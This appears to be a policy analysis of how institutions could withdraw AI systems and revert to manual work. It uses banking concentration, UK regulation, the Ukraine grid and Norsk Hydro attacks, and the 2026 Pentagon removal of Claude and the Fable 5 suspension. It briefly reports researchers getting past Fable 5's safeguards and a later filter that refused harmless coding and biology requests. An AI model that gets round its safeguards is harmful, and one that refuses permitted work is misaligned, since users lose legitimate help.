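One company can also serve a whole industry without receiving most of its AI spending. According to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026), Anthropic says the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use Claude, and Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through it. If each bank gave Claude a tenth of its AI work, Anthropic's market share among them would be 10 percent, but a Claude outage would affect all ten. The harm would depend on whether the banks used Claude to answer routine emails or to approve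 payments.

### A problem shared by many firms

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority also run an AI Consortium of banks, insurers, technology companies and researchers. Its members reported in February 2026 that firms often cannot tell how a supplier's model works or when it will change, and that updates can come at short notice, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They also worried that computing power and specialist staff come from too few places for firms to respond well when a widely used service fails.

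By its June meeting, the consortium had surveyed its members' professional contacts. According to the Bank of England's minutes of the meeting, concentration was strongest in models and computing power, where firms have few alternatives. The survey also suggested that firms were relying more on software as a service, in which the supplier hosts the model and customers use it over the internet. A supplier can be harder to replace under this arrangement than when the firm runs the model itself. The minutes contain no market shares, and a survey of members' own contacts is unlikely to represent the whole industry.

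The consortium also distinguished outages, whose effects can spread between firms within minutes, from related errors that spread gradually across firms and may go unnoticed until someone compares them. If one bank's model wrongly rejects 2 percent of mortgage applicants, those applicants can go elsewhere unless every bank uses that model. Concentration therefore increases both the danger of leaving a faulty model on and the harm from switching it off. In the notation used earlier, it raises both *A* and *C*, so withdrawal may become more or less feasible.

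### Has the Treasury designated AI companies as critical?

Britain can place a supplier under direct oversight if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Parliament created this regime for "critical third parties" in 2023, but the Treasury did not designate any until July 2026. The UK government announced the first four, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

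None of the nine is primarily a developer of AI models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. Google and Microsoft supply models, but the oversight covers only services that are systemically important to finance, so Google Cloud's designation does not necessarily extend to Gemini.

Parliament's Treasury Committee had called for the major AI and cloud providers to be on the list by the end of 2026. The Bank of England's deputy governor replied in April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), that the Treasury could add an AI provider to the list if the failure of its services would threaten financial stability. Breeden wrote that firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that posed a systemic risk, but expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly".

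A designation is a useful sign that officials consider a supplier hard to do without. The number of designations is less useful, because it depends on how quickly officials gather evidence and how many suppliers they want to oversee. The Treasury expects the total to stay small. The European Union has designated 19 technology providers under its own version of the regime, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, but the higher number isn't evidence that European banks depend more on technology than British ones. From 2027, British firms will have to give regulators more detail about their suppliers, which may provide better data than the list of designations.

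The regime is meant to keep critical services running. Regulators can demand information from a supplier, assess how well it would recover from a failure, and set rules for it. These powers should make unplanned outages rarer, but they don't prepare banks for a deliberate withdrawal of AI. They could even make withdrawal harder, since a bank whose AI almost never fails has less reason to pay for a fallback.

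### One order or many?

A shutdown is easier to order when few companies provide AI. If a single company provides all of a country's AI, the government has to instruct only that company. With ten providers, it has to instruct all ten, and customers of the nine that obey may move to the one that refuses. Suppose each provider has a 95 percent chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is 95 percent with one provider, 86 percent with three and 60 percent with ten. Providers in one country answer to the same courts, so their decisions would not really be independent, but a foreign company might well refuse.

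Switching off one AI provider is easier when supply is spread across many providers. If ten equal providers share the market and one has to stop, the other nine can replace it by each doing about 11 percent more work. If there is only one provider, stopping it means stopping all AI, and a government might hesitate to order that over a moderate fault.

The disruption from a complete withdrawal, by contrast, depends very little on the number of providers. If all AI in the hypothetical hospital's triage stops, its two nurses can sort 12 of the 30 patients who arrive each hour, whether the AI came from one company or ten. The concentration index therefore doesn't indicate fallback coverage. A country could break up its largest AI company and reduce the index from 10,000 to 1,000 while its nurses continued to lose the ability to work without AI. Replacing a provider would become easier, but a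 complete withdrawal would be just as disruptive as before and harder to enforce.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so every user with suitable hardware can become their own provider. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board found that closed models generally performed better and were more widely used, although 6 of the 25 top language models on one public leaderboard that July had open-source licences. How well an open model can replace a closed one depends on how far behind it is. If the best open model is three months behind the best closed ones, users who switch to it get roughly what the best closed models could do three months earlier.

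A gap of that size would make closed models fairly easy to replace in terms of quality. A bank that lost access to all of them in December could switch to an open model roughly as good as the closed models of early September, which would be good enough for almost anything the bank was already doing then. If the gap were a year, the bank might lose abilities it had come to rely on. The gap on a particular task can be larger than average benchmark scores suggest, so the bank would have to test the open model on its own work.

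The gap also does not measure the time needed to switch. The bank has to find computers to run the open model, connect the model to its other software and check that it works safely. If that takes two months, the bank does without AI for two months, however good the model is. It could shorten the delay by keeping an open model installed and tested, but it would then have to maintain a system it may never need.

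Users who download a model no longer depend on its developer, but they still need machines to run it on. In the example with three developers, suppose the largest one stops and all its customers switch to an open model on the cloud it had used. That cloud still serves 80 percent of the market, and the index for the cloud layer stays at 6,800. A firm can avoid this by running the model on its own computers. The Financial Stability Board points out that small language models suit this particularly well because they need much less computing power.

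Open weights make it harder to switch AI off altogether. A developer can stop serving a closed model to everyone within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A financial regulator could still order the banks it supervises to stop using them. Other users are harder to find, so a government might turn to the cloud companies instead. Many users have to rent the powerful hardware that the largest open models need, so orders to three cloud providers could stop much of these models' use. The concentration that makes the cloud layer fragile would help the government enforce the withdrawal. The orders would not affect models running on private machines.

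An order to cloud companies to switch off AI systems would have to be precise, because the same cloud services also handle email, medical records and bank transfers. According to the Bank of England's record of the AI Consortium's February meeting, some members gave the example of a kill switch that shuts off one system and also impedes payments across the financial system. Cloud companies would need a way to identify the AI programs and stop them separately.

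Whether open models help or hinder a shutdown also depends on the reason for it. If one closed model has a fault that others lack, customers can switch to an open one, which makes the faulty model less disruptive to withdraw. But if the danger is an ability that any sufficiently advanced model would have, such as designing a weapon, developers of open models may later catch up and release a model with the same ability. Withdrawing the closed models would then do little more than delay the danger, unless governments also prevented developers from publishing new weights.

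## How quickly can institutions return to manual operation?

A bank that keeps a spare model installed can change AI suppliers quickly, but it may still need days to return to working without AI. This reversion time runs from the decision to stop the AI until the fallback delivers the minimum output the institution can accept.

If *T* is the reversion time and *t* is the time allowed before the AI must be off, the service is interrupted for *T* − *t*, or not at all if *t* is longer. The harm stays bearable only if

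*T* − *t* ≤ *M*

where *M* is the longest interruption the service can bear.

A hypothetical bank uses AI to screen payments for fraud but still employs enough trained screeners to check every payment by hand, so its fallback coverage is 100 percent. When ordered to stop the AI, managers need 2 hours to confirm the order, 10 hours to bring the screeners in from other departments, 16 hours to restore their access to customer records and 8 hours to test the procedure. These steps take 36 hours in total, but the bank can hold payments for only 12 hours before customers start missing wages and rent. The bank cannot return to manual screening in time even though it has enough staff, and hiring more screeners would not help.

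With a day's notice, the bank would just manage to return to manual operation in time, because it could do the first 24 hours of preparation while the AI was still running. It could also cut the reversion time to 12 hours by making sure that screeners always had access to the records and could start work within 2 hours of a call.

### How good is the evidence?

An institution that says it could revert in 12 hours can support this with four kinds of evidence, ranked here from weakest to strongest.

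| Evidence | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Whether somebody has worked out the steps | Whether the steps work, and whether the people named in the plan still work there |
| Tabletop exercise, in which managers talk through a scenario | Who decides what, and in what order | How fast anyone can do the work |
| Partial drill, with one team or for a few hours | Skills, tools and access to records | Full volume, bottlenecks elsewhere and fatigue |
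| Full period without AI at normal volume | The whole operation at once | Longer withdrawals, and those that also affect suppliers and neighbours |

Even a detailed recovery plan may need many improvements. In January 2016, two bodies that oversee the American power grid reviewed nine utilities and found that all had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout. According to E&E News, their report included 102 pages of ways to strengthen those plans.

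A partial drill can mislead if it is too small to reach a bottleneck. If four caseworkers from the benefits office described earlier spend a day without AI, they finish 240 cases and one supervisor approves them all by evening. Scaling that result up to 40 caseworkers suggests that the office could complete 2,400 cases a day, but its four supervisors can approve only 1,200.

Full drills are expensive and sometimes dangerous. A hospital can't make patients wait just to measure how much its nurses have slowed down. It could instead keep the AI running but hide its assessments from the nurses, and alert a doctor whenever the AI's assessment differs widely from a nurse's. This would show how fast and how well the nurses work without AI at normal patient volume, although they might be calmer than in a real withdrawal.

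An unannounced drill gives a more realistic reversion time, because managers who choose the date will probably put extra staff on duty. To use reversion time as an indicator, the institution would repeat the same drill every year and record how many hours it took to reach 50, 80 and 100 percent of normal output. An increase from 12 hours to 20 would be a warning even if the staff still finished all the work eventually.

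The Norwegian colonoscopy trial described earlier resembled a drill, because the researchers took the doctors' AI away. It measured how well the doctors performed without AI, but the removal was planned as part of the study, so the result doesn't show how quickly a clinic could respond to a sudden order to switch AI off.

### Do any rules require working without AI?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires European banks and insurers to have a sufficiently tested exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must plan how it would move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house. In either case it could use another AI model, so these exit rules do not require any firm to be able to work without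 AI.

Contracts for such services must also include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service running while the customer moves. This makes *t* longer in the formula above, but it would not help if a government ordered the AI off overnight.

British financial rules address *M* more directly. A firm must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption the service can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable. The tolerance must include a length of time. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

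The rules let firms choose how to stay within their tolerances for disruption. A bank with a 12-hour tolerance for payments could meet it with clerks, an old rule-based filter or a rival AI model. If the bank tests only the loss of one supplier, it can pass by switching to another, and the test provides no evidence about whether it could operate without AI. Regulators could change that without writing a new rule by asking firms to include the loss of all AI models in their test scenarios.

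*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the official guidance that comes closest to calling for withdrawal, but it is voluntary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical systems, such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic lights.

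CISA advises operators to ensure that every process that uses AI can revert to "traditional automation or manual" operation. It also advises them to set performance and safety thresholds below which a system without AI takes over, and to cover how to bypass a failed AI system in their emergency procedures. When they buy equipment with built-in AI, they should specify when they can turn those features off, and ask whether it can work without a constant internet connection.

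The guidance also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and recommends training them to check its output against other evidence, including temperature readings, vibration and their own senses. It does not specify how quickly a plant must return to manual operation, how much output it must maintain or how often staff should practise, so a water company could follow most of the advice without ever operating for a day without AI.

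Going back to traditional automation also counts as withdrawal. It may be much quicker than going back to manual work, provided the older software is still installed and someone still understands it.

### Ukraine's electricity distributors, 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers used the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine to open breakers at more than 50 substations. This cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

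The hackers also tried to prevent recovery. They disabled the devices that let control centres operate the breakers remotely, wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls. Engineers therefore drove to the substations, switched them to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, an organisation that trains cybersecurity specialists, found that the engineers restored all service within three to six hours. One of the distributors, Kyivoblenergo, had reconnected its 80,000 customers by 18:56, less than three and a half hours after the intrusion began.

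The Ukrainian power distributors relied on manual operation for far longer than the blackout lasted. Idaho National Laboratory notes that they still could not operate the breakers remotely more than two months later. Sobczak and Behr (2016) report in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode. Customers had their power back, but the companies were less able to deal with the next fault. American investigators who interviewed staff wrote in CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* that all three distributors were still running under constrained operations.

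The quick recovery depended on substations that still had manual controls from Soviet times and on experienced crews who knew where to go and which breakers to look for. SANS also points out that a local grid that loses its control system keeps supplying power until something changes the position of a breaker, so the crews had to undo the hackers' switching only once rather than run the grid by hand from minute to minute.

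The distributors were also lucky that customers could wait. Temperatures that day reached 10 to 15°C in much of the country, although Kyiv averages about −2°C that month. Hospitals had backup generators, and many people were used to power cuts. On a freezing night in a city without generators, *M* might have been shorter than six hours, and the same response would then have been too slow.

It is doubtful whether larger or more automated utilities could do the same. Marty Edwards, who ran the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier to maintain with staff in one small region than across several states. Tom Fanning, the head of the utility Southern Company, was more optimistic and pointed out that the industry used to run by hand. But the people who ran it that way may have retired. One of three grid experts who argued for a partial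 return to older controls remembered a man who slept at his substation and changed settings when told to.

Cris Thomas, a security strategist, said that pursuing manual operation at the expense of better cyber defences would be a step backward. The objection has some force, since an employee kept on to run systems by hand would draw a salary for years in which nothing went wrong. But better defences against hackers would not help a utility that had to switch off its own AI because of a fault.

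SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) emphasises that the attack was also small on a national scale. The attack is good evidence about three distributors in one country, but much weaker evidence about a withdrawal of AI systems in which every utility needs its crews at the same time.

### Norsk Hydro, 2019

On 19 March 2019 criminals used ransomware to lock files on thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company refused to pay, shut down its networks and rebuilt its systems from backups. Managers handwrote the warning notice at headquarters because nobody could use a printer.

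After a ransomware attack, how long Hydro operated manually varied by system. TIME's *This Company Was Hit With a Devastating Ransomware Attack* reports that the company tracked production and finances on paper for about three weeks, and that some systems took up to three months to return. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of media relations, describes six to eight weeks in which most of the group worked as if it had thrown out its computers and phones.

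Existing employees did most of the work, some in double shifts. Briggs (2019) recounts in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* that retired employees who knew the old paper system also volunteered to return to their plants. They were useful because some machines had become so automated that no current employee had ever run them by hand. Hydro had also removed manual controls from some machinery. Molland told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that it made sense to put some of those controls back.

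After the cyber attack, Hydro's power plants and alumina production ran normally, and its smelters and rolling mills ran close to normal with more manual work. The division that shapes aluminium into profiles and building parts lost the most output. The figures below come from Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019), from its updates of 21 March and 1 April, and from AlCircle's *Hydro's Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity*.

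| Date in 2019 | Days after the attack | Extrusion and tubing units | Building Systems unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 2 | About 50% of capacity across the division | No separate figure |
| 26 March | 7 | 70–80% | Almost at a standstill |
| 28 March | 9 | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| 1 April | 13 | 85% | About 60% |

How long Hydro took to return to manual operation therefore depended on the business unit and the output required. The extrusion and tubing units took about two days to reach half of normal output. Reaching 80 percent took a week or more, and Building Systems had not reached that level after 13 days.

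These percentages probably overstate what people could do by hand. Hydro met some early orders from stock, which would have run out, and part of the later improvement may have come from repaired computers. The product mix also changed. Jo De Vliegher, the chief information officer, told TIME that some sophisticated products can't be made without advanced automation, so plants concentrated on simpler orders that they knew workers could produce manually. A plant that makes its usual tonnage in simple parts can look fully recovered even though it still can't fill orders for complex ones.

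The factories could keep going because they were not directly connected to the company's shared computer platform. But they lacked information such as customer lists and order books. At most sites, people searched wastepaper baskets for printouts. At Lichtervelde in Belgium, a sales manager who distrusted the computers had printed all the orders every Monday and put them in a ring binder, and the plant worked almost as usual.

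Hydro's *Cyber attack* puts the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner, or roughly $90 million at the time, though other accounts give $70 million. The preliminary estimate for the first full week was 300 to 350 million kroner, around 40 percent of the kroner total. Much of the loss came while the company was still learning to work by hand, when a faster switch to manual operation would have saved the most.

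Hydro had detailed plans for a cyberattack and had trained its organisation, down to individual plants, to mobilise quickly. Molland credited this preparation with keeping the response orderly, but said nobody had envisaged an attack of this scope. Running even one highly automated plant for a day with the computers off would probably have revealed the missing controls and order books.

### Is ordinary automation a fair comparison?

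Neither company lost an AI system, so both cases could be poor guides to withdrawing AI. They exaggerate the difficulty in some respects, because an insurer that stopped using AI would still have its email, printers and customer records, and no hacker would be sabotaging the recovery.

Ukraine's return to manual operation makes withdrawing AI look too easy in another respect. An engineer there could restore power to thousands of homes by closing one breaker, and the power then stayed on. When an AI system that decides insurance claims is switched off, clerks have to decide every new claim for as long as it stays off, so the labour needed grows with the number of claims.

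A factory can operate manually for a few weeks with double shifts and volunteers, but withdrawing an AI system permanently needs a normal rota and new recruits. An institution should therefore record how long it can sustain manual operation as well as how soon it can start.

The two cases are well known partly because they went well. By contrast, when hackers hit Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021, it paid them $4.4 million, and the incident led to widespread fuel shortages. A fair estimate of how often institutions manage to return to manual operation would have to include those that failed or never tried.

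The cases still help identify what a return to manual operation depends on. In both, people needed equipment they could operate by hand and colleagues who remembered how. At Hydro they also needed records they could read without the failed system. The same requirements apply to institutions that use AI, which can check all of them before an emergency. The cases are much less useful for predicting how many hours or staff a hospital or bank would need.

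### Work that people never did by hand

Ukraine's distributors and most of Hydro's factories could go back to a method that had worked before, but some uses of AI have no earlier method to go back to.

| Function that uses AI | What did the work before | What happens if the AI stops |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding insurance claims | Clerks | Clerks decide more slowly |
| Predicting when a generator will fail | Inspections and fixed maintenance schedules | More breakdowns, or parts replaced too early |
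| Balancing loads in a local controller | Conventional control software | The older software takes over if it is still installed |
| Checking millions of card payments within a second each | Fixed rules, with people reviewing a few payments | More fraud or more wrongly refused payments |
| Answering customers in 50 languages at any hour | Nothing on this scale | Shorter hours and fewer languages |
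| Supervising thousands of AI agents | Nothing | The work disappears along with the agents |

Many industrial uses belong near the top of this table. CISA gives the fictional example of an AI system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25 percent. An operator who switched it off would lose that improvement but could return to scheduled maintenance and keep producing electricity.

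Fraud screening for card payments is a harder case. People can judge whether a payment looks suspicious, but they have never screened millions of payments, each within a second. A bank could truthfully report that people used to screen payments for fraud and still be unable to return to that method. An inventory should therefore record the largest volume that people or simpler tools have ever handled.

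The lack of an earlier manual method is a problem only if the task must still be done after the AI systems are switched off. Nobody has to supervise AI agents once they have stopped. But a computer network would still need defending against attacks that use AI if only the defender had to stop using its AI systems, and human analysts have never done that work at the speed of an automated attacker.

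If no earlier procedure did the AI system's job, the institution has nothing to revert to, and *T* is the time it needs to invent one. It can reduce that time by designing a smaller service in advance. Hydro's emergency orders are an example, because the company already knew which products its workers could make by hand. A bank could similarly decide which payments to process first, and a customer service department could choose which five languages to keep.

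A start-up that has used AI since its first day has no manual procedure of its own to return to, even if older competitors do the same work with clerks. To work manually, it would have to hire people from those competitors, which might work for one start-up but not for a whole industry at once.

Hydro's retirees could still run the old machines in 2019, but institutions lose people with manual experience over time. For each important function, an institution could record the date when people last ran it at normal volume without AI. If that date is ten years ago, most of the people who did the work may have left, and reverting may take as long as training their successors.

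## What happened when working AI models were withdrawn?

Norsk Hydro and the Ukrainian electricity distributors lost ordinary computer systems to attackers. In 2026 the US government twice forced the withdrawal of AI models that were working normally. It ordered the US Department of Defense to remove Anthropic's Claude, which took about seven months. It also issued the June order that led Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within hours. Both events are closer to a deliberate shutdown than an accidental outage is, because someone chose to withdraw useful AI and others had to find a way to carry on without it.

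### The order to remove Claude

Anthropic won clearance for Claude in classified military work in late 2024, in partnership with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a company that supplies data-analysis software to the armed forces. By early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

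The department's leaders seem to have noticed this dependence almost by accident. After the American raid on Venezuela in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took it as a sign that the Pentagon might lose access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the software could fail or refuse a request during the next such operation. The leadership then realised, in Michael's words, that it was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

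The two sides then disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth gave the military six months to phase them out and declared the company a supply-chain risk. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military started using Claude in the war just as the phase-out began.

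In a memo dated 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and contractors the same time to remove them from their defence work. Davies would consider exemptions only for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only she could grant one, and the unit that wanted it had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) adds that Davies reserved exemptions for "rare and extraordinary circumstances" and told officials to deal first with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence.

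On 2 April Davies issued a second, almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days, with a deadline of 29 September. One important difference, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), was that the new memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

Michael told reporters that he estimated about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models by 10 September. He expected to finish the move by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 5 October a Pentagon official said that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC report cited in Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

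| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban | 0 |
| 6 March | Davies sends her first memo | 7 |
| 2 April | Davies sends her second memo and restarts the 180 days | 34 |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | 83 |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notifies its contractors | 132 |
| 27 August | Hegseth's original deadline passes | 181 |
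| 10 September | Michael estimates that the move is 90 percent complete | 195 |
| 29 September | The final deadline passes | 214 |
| 5 October | An official says that use has ended | 220 |

Other developers' models took over the work. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban, and the Pentagon soon brought in Elon Musk's xAI. In early June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

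Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute. He also said that users of Maven, Palantir's intelligence platform, liked one replacement, the newer versions of ChatGPT, "a lot better" than Anthropic's models, and found another, xAI's Grok, much faster than both. He gave no figures for speed or accuracy, and he had an obvious reason to describe the change as a success because he had led the failed negotiations.

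Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a private Claude account at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the gap to features missing from GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, which could not run agents or connect to an email inbox. Claude might have been just as slow under the same restrictions, so the gap doesn't measure what the military lost by removing it.

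### When did Claude leave Maven?

Accounts conflict on when the military stopped using Claude in Maven, the most important system. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago". But former defence officials and contractors, most of them speaking anonymously, told the BBC that the military used Claude until late September for intelligence analysis and for operations against Iran. Genbeta reported that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after Hegseth's August deadline.

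One side may be wrong. Former officials' information can be out of date, and Michael had a reason to report quick progress. The two sides may also have meant different things by a completed move. Maven serves several parts of the military, which did not all have to switch on the same day. A Marine Corps colonel said as early as 20 March that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Engineers could have made a new model the default while leaving Claude available to some teams. Michael might have counted that as a completed move, while a contractor who still saw Claude on the screen would not.

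Daily records of the number of requests to each model would settle the question and measure progress better than a list of teams that have officially switched. If 95 of 100 teams have moved to a new model, but the other five have always sent half of all requests, the removal is 95 percent complete when measured by teams but only 50 percent complete when measured by requests.

The amount of work to be moved can also grow during a removal if an agency starts new tasks on the old model while moving existing ones. In April the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's new Mythos Preview model despite the ban, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It also reported that the military was broadening its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that the tools threatened national security.

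### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for every customer the same day.

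The US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way past the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic disagreed that the finding justified recalling a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". All its other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, its latest model before Fable 5.

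Many customers went back to Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the developer RAXXO Studios describes moving its automated processes to that model. The software company Cosmic automatically rerouted some customers' work to it. Customers who had used Opus 4.8 until the Tuesday could return to it on the Friday with the same instructions and habits.

Older models were a poor substitute for some tasks. A writer at the technology site ServeTheHome had a software project "stopped in its tracks" because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it than Fable 5. The consultancy Gartner advised companies to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality or different behaviour, and to choose approved alternatives, such as models from OpenAI or Google, for the rest. Gartner also warned them not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback. Some companies first had to find out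 which of their tools used the suspended models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommended this step.

The order also ended access to Mythos 5 for parts of the NSA, although the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Martindale's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) reports that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that the US government could cut off a model so suddenly.

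These accounts can't be used to estimate the total loss. They come from a few people who chose to write about their experience, and people whose projects stopped are more likely to write than people who lost ten minutes changing a setting. Customers also had reason to expect the models back, so they could postpone their hardest tasks, as in an outage. According to InfoQ (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration wanted the problem fixed and Fable 5 back in general release as soon as possible.

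On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began returning to customers on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic disabled it. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

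Fable 5 returned with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique. The filter blocked it in over 99 percent of cases, but it also stopped harmless programming requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions in biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

### How the two cases compare

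| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since adoption | More than a year | Three days |
| Depth of integration | Part of classified systems and contractors' software | New projects, and existing tools that customers had just switched over |
| Substitutes at the start | No other large language model known to be running on classified networks | Older Claude models and rivals, available at once |
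| Time allowed | Six months, later extended | None |
| Time to complete | About seven months | Hours |
| Exemptions | Possible for critical work with no viable alternative | None at first; selected US organisations regained Mythos 5 after two weeks |
| Return of the model | None by early October | From 1 July |

The completion times of the two withdrawals measure different things, so they don't show that an AI model takes longer to remove the longer it has been in use. In June, Anthropic cut off access centrally after three days of use. The withdrawal took hours and counted as complete when the models became unavailable, whether or not customers had found substitutes. The Pentagon, after a year of use, let people keep Claude while they prepared to do without it, and its seven-month withdrawal counted as complete only when the last of them had moved. A fair comparison would need the time Fable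 5's customers took to return to normal output, which nobody seems to have measured.

In the notation of the previous section, Anthropic's customers had a *t* of zero, so any time they needed to adapt became an interruption. The Pentagon's units had a *t* of about 180 days, so they could have taken a very long time to adapt without any interruption. If Anthropic had cut off the Pentagon on 27 February, the removal would have taken an afternoon, and the military would have lost its only approved language model in the week it went to war.

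The cases also differ in several ways at once, so they can't show which difference mattered most. The Pentagon had used Claude for longer, had built it into more systems and had stricter rules for approving a substitute. A bank that had used a deeply integrated model for a year, but already had a rival model installed, might have finished switching in a week. Separating these causes would require data on many removals, or at least on many units within one removal, with different starting dates and substitutes.

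Integration at the Pentagon may also have been shallower than the seven months suggest. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places and could not launch weapons. A source close to Palantir said that swapping one model for another was simple. The slow work was removing each connection, getting the replacement through security reviews and retraining people. Kahn also worried that users who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes would keep looking for them and miss the new model's different ones. An institution could therefore finish a replacement on time and still make more errors for a while.

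### Neither case was a withdrawal from AI

The government planned to replace Claude before it issued the ban. In mid-February a senior official said there would have to be "an orderly replacement" if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Michael wanted every leading model on the same terms because he needed redundancy. While the department was giving up Claude, parts of it were making AI compulsory. In September one official told Vincent that staff had to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office.

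The removal of Claude shows very little about fallback coverage, because the Pentagon switched to ChatGPT and Grok and did not have to find out how much of the work analysts could do unaided. A source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that the military mainly used it to sift and summarise intelligence reports. The retired admiral Mark Montgomery said that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. Nobody has published how many of those targets analysts could have assessed without AI.

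The Fable 5 case is even less informative about doing without AI. Three days is too short for anyone to lose a skill or for a company to dismiss the staff who previously did the work. Opus 4.8 was also a very capable model, and customers had used it the week before.

Pentagon units that could go back to working by hand did not have to wait for a rival model to pass its security review. The department could have told all its analysts to do that in March. Instead, for months during a war, it kept using a product that it had called an unacceptable risk. This tentatively suggests that an immediate withdrawal would have been more disruptive than officials were willing to accept, so that *C* was greater than *A*. But it doesn't show whether *C* was high because work without Claude was very difficult, or *A* was low because officials didn't think Claude was very dangerous.

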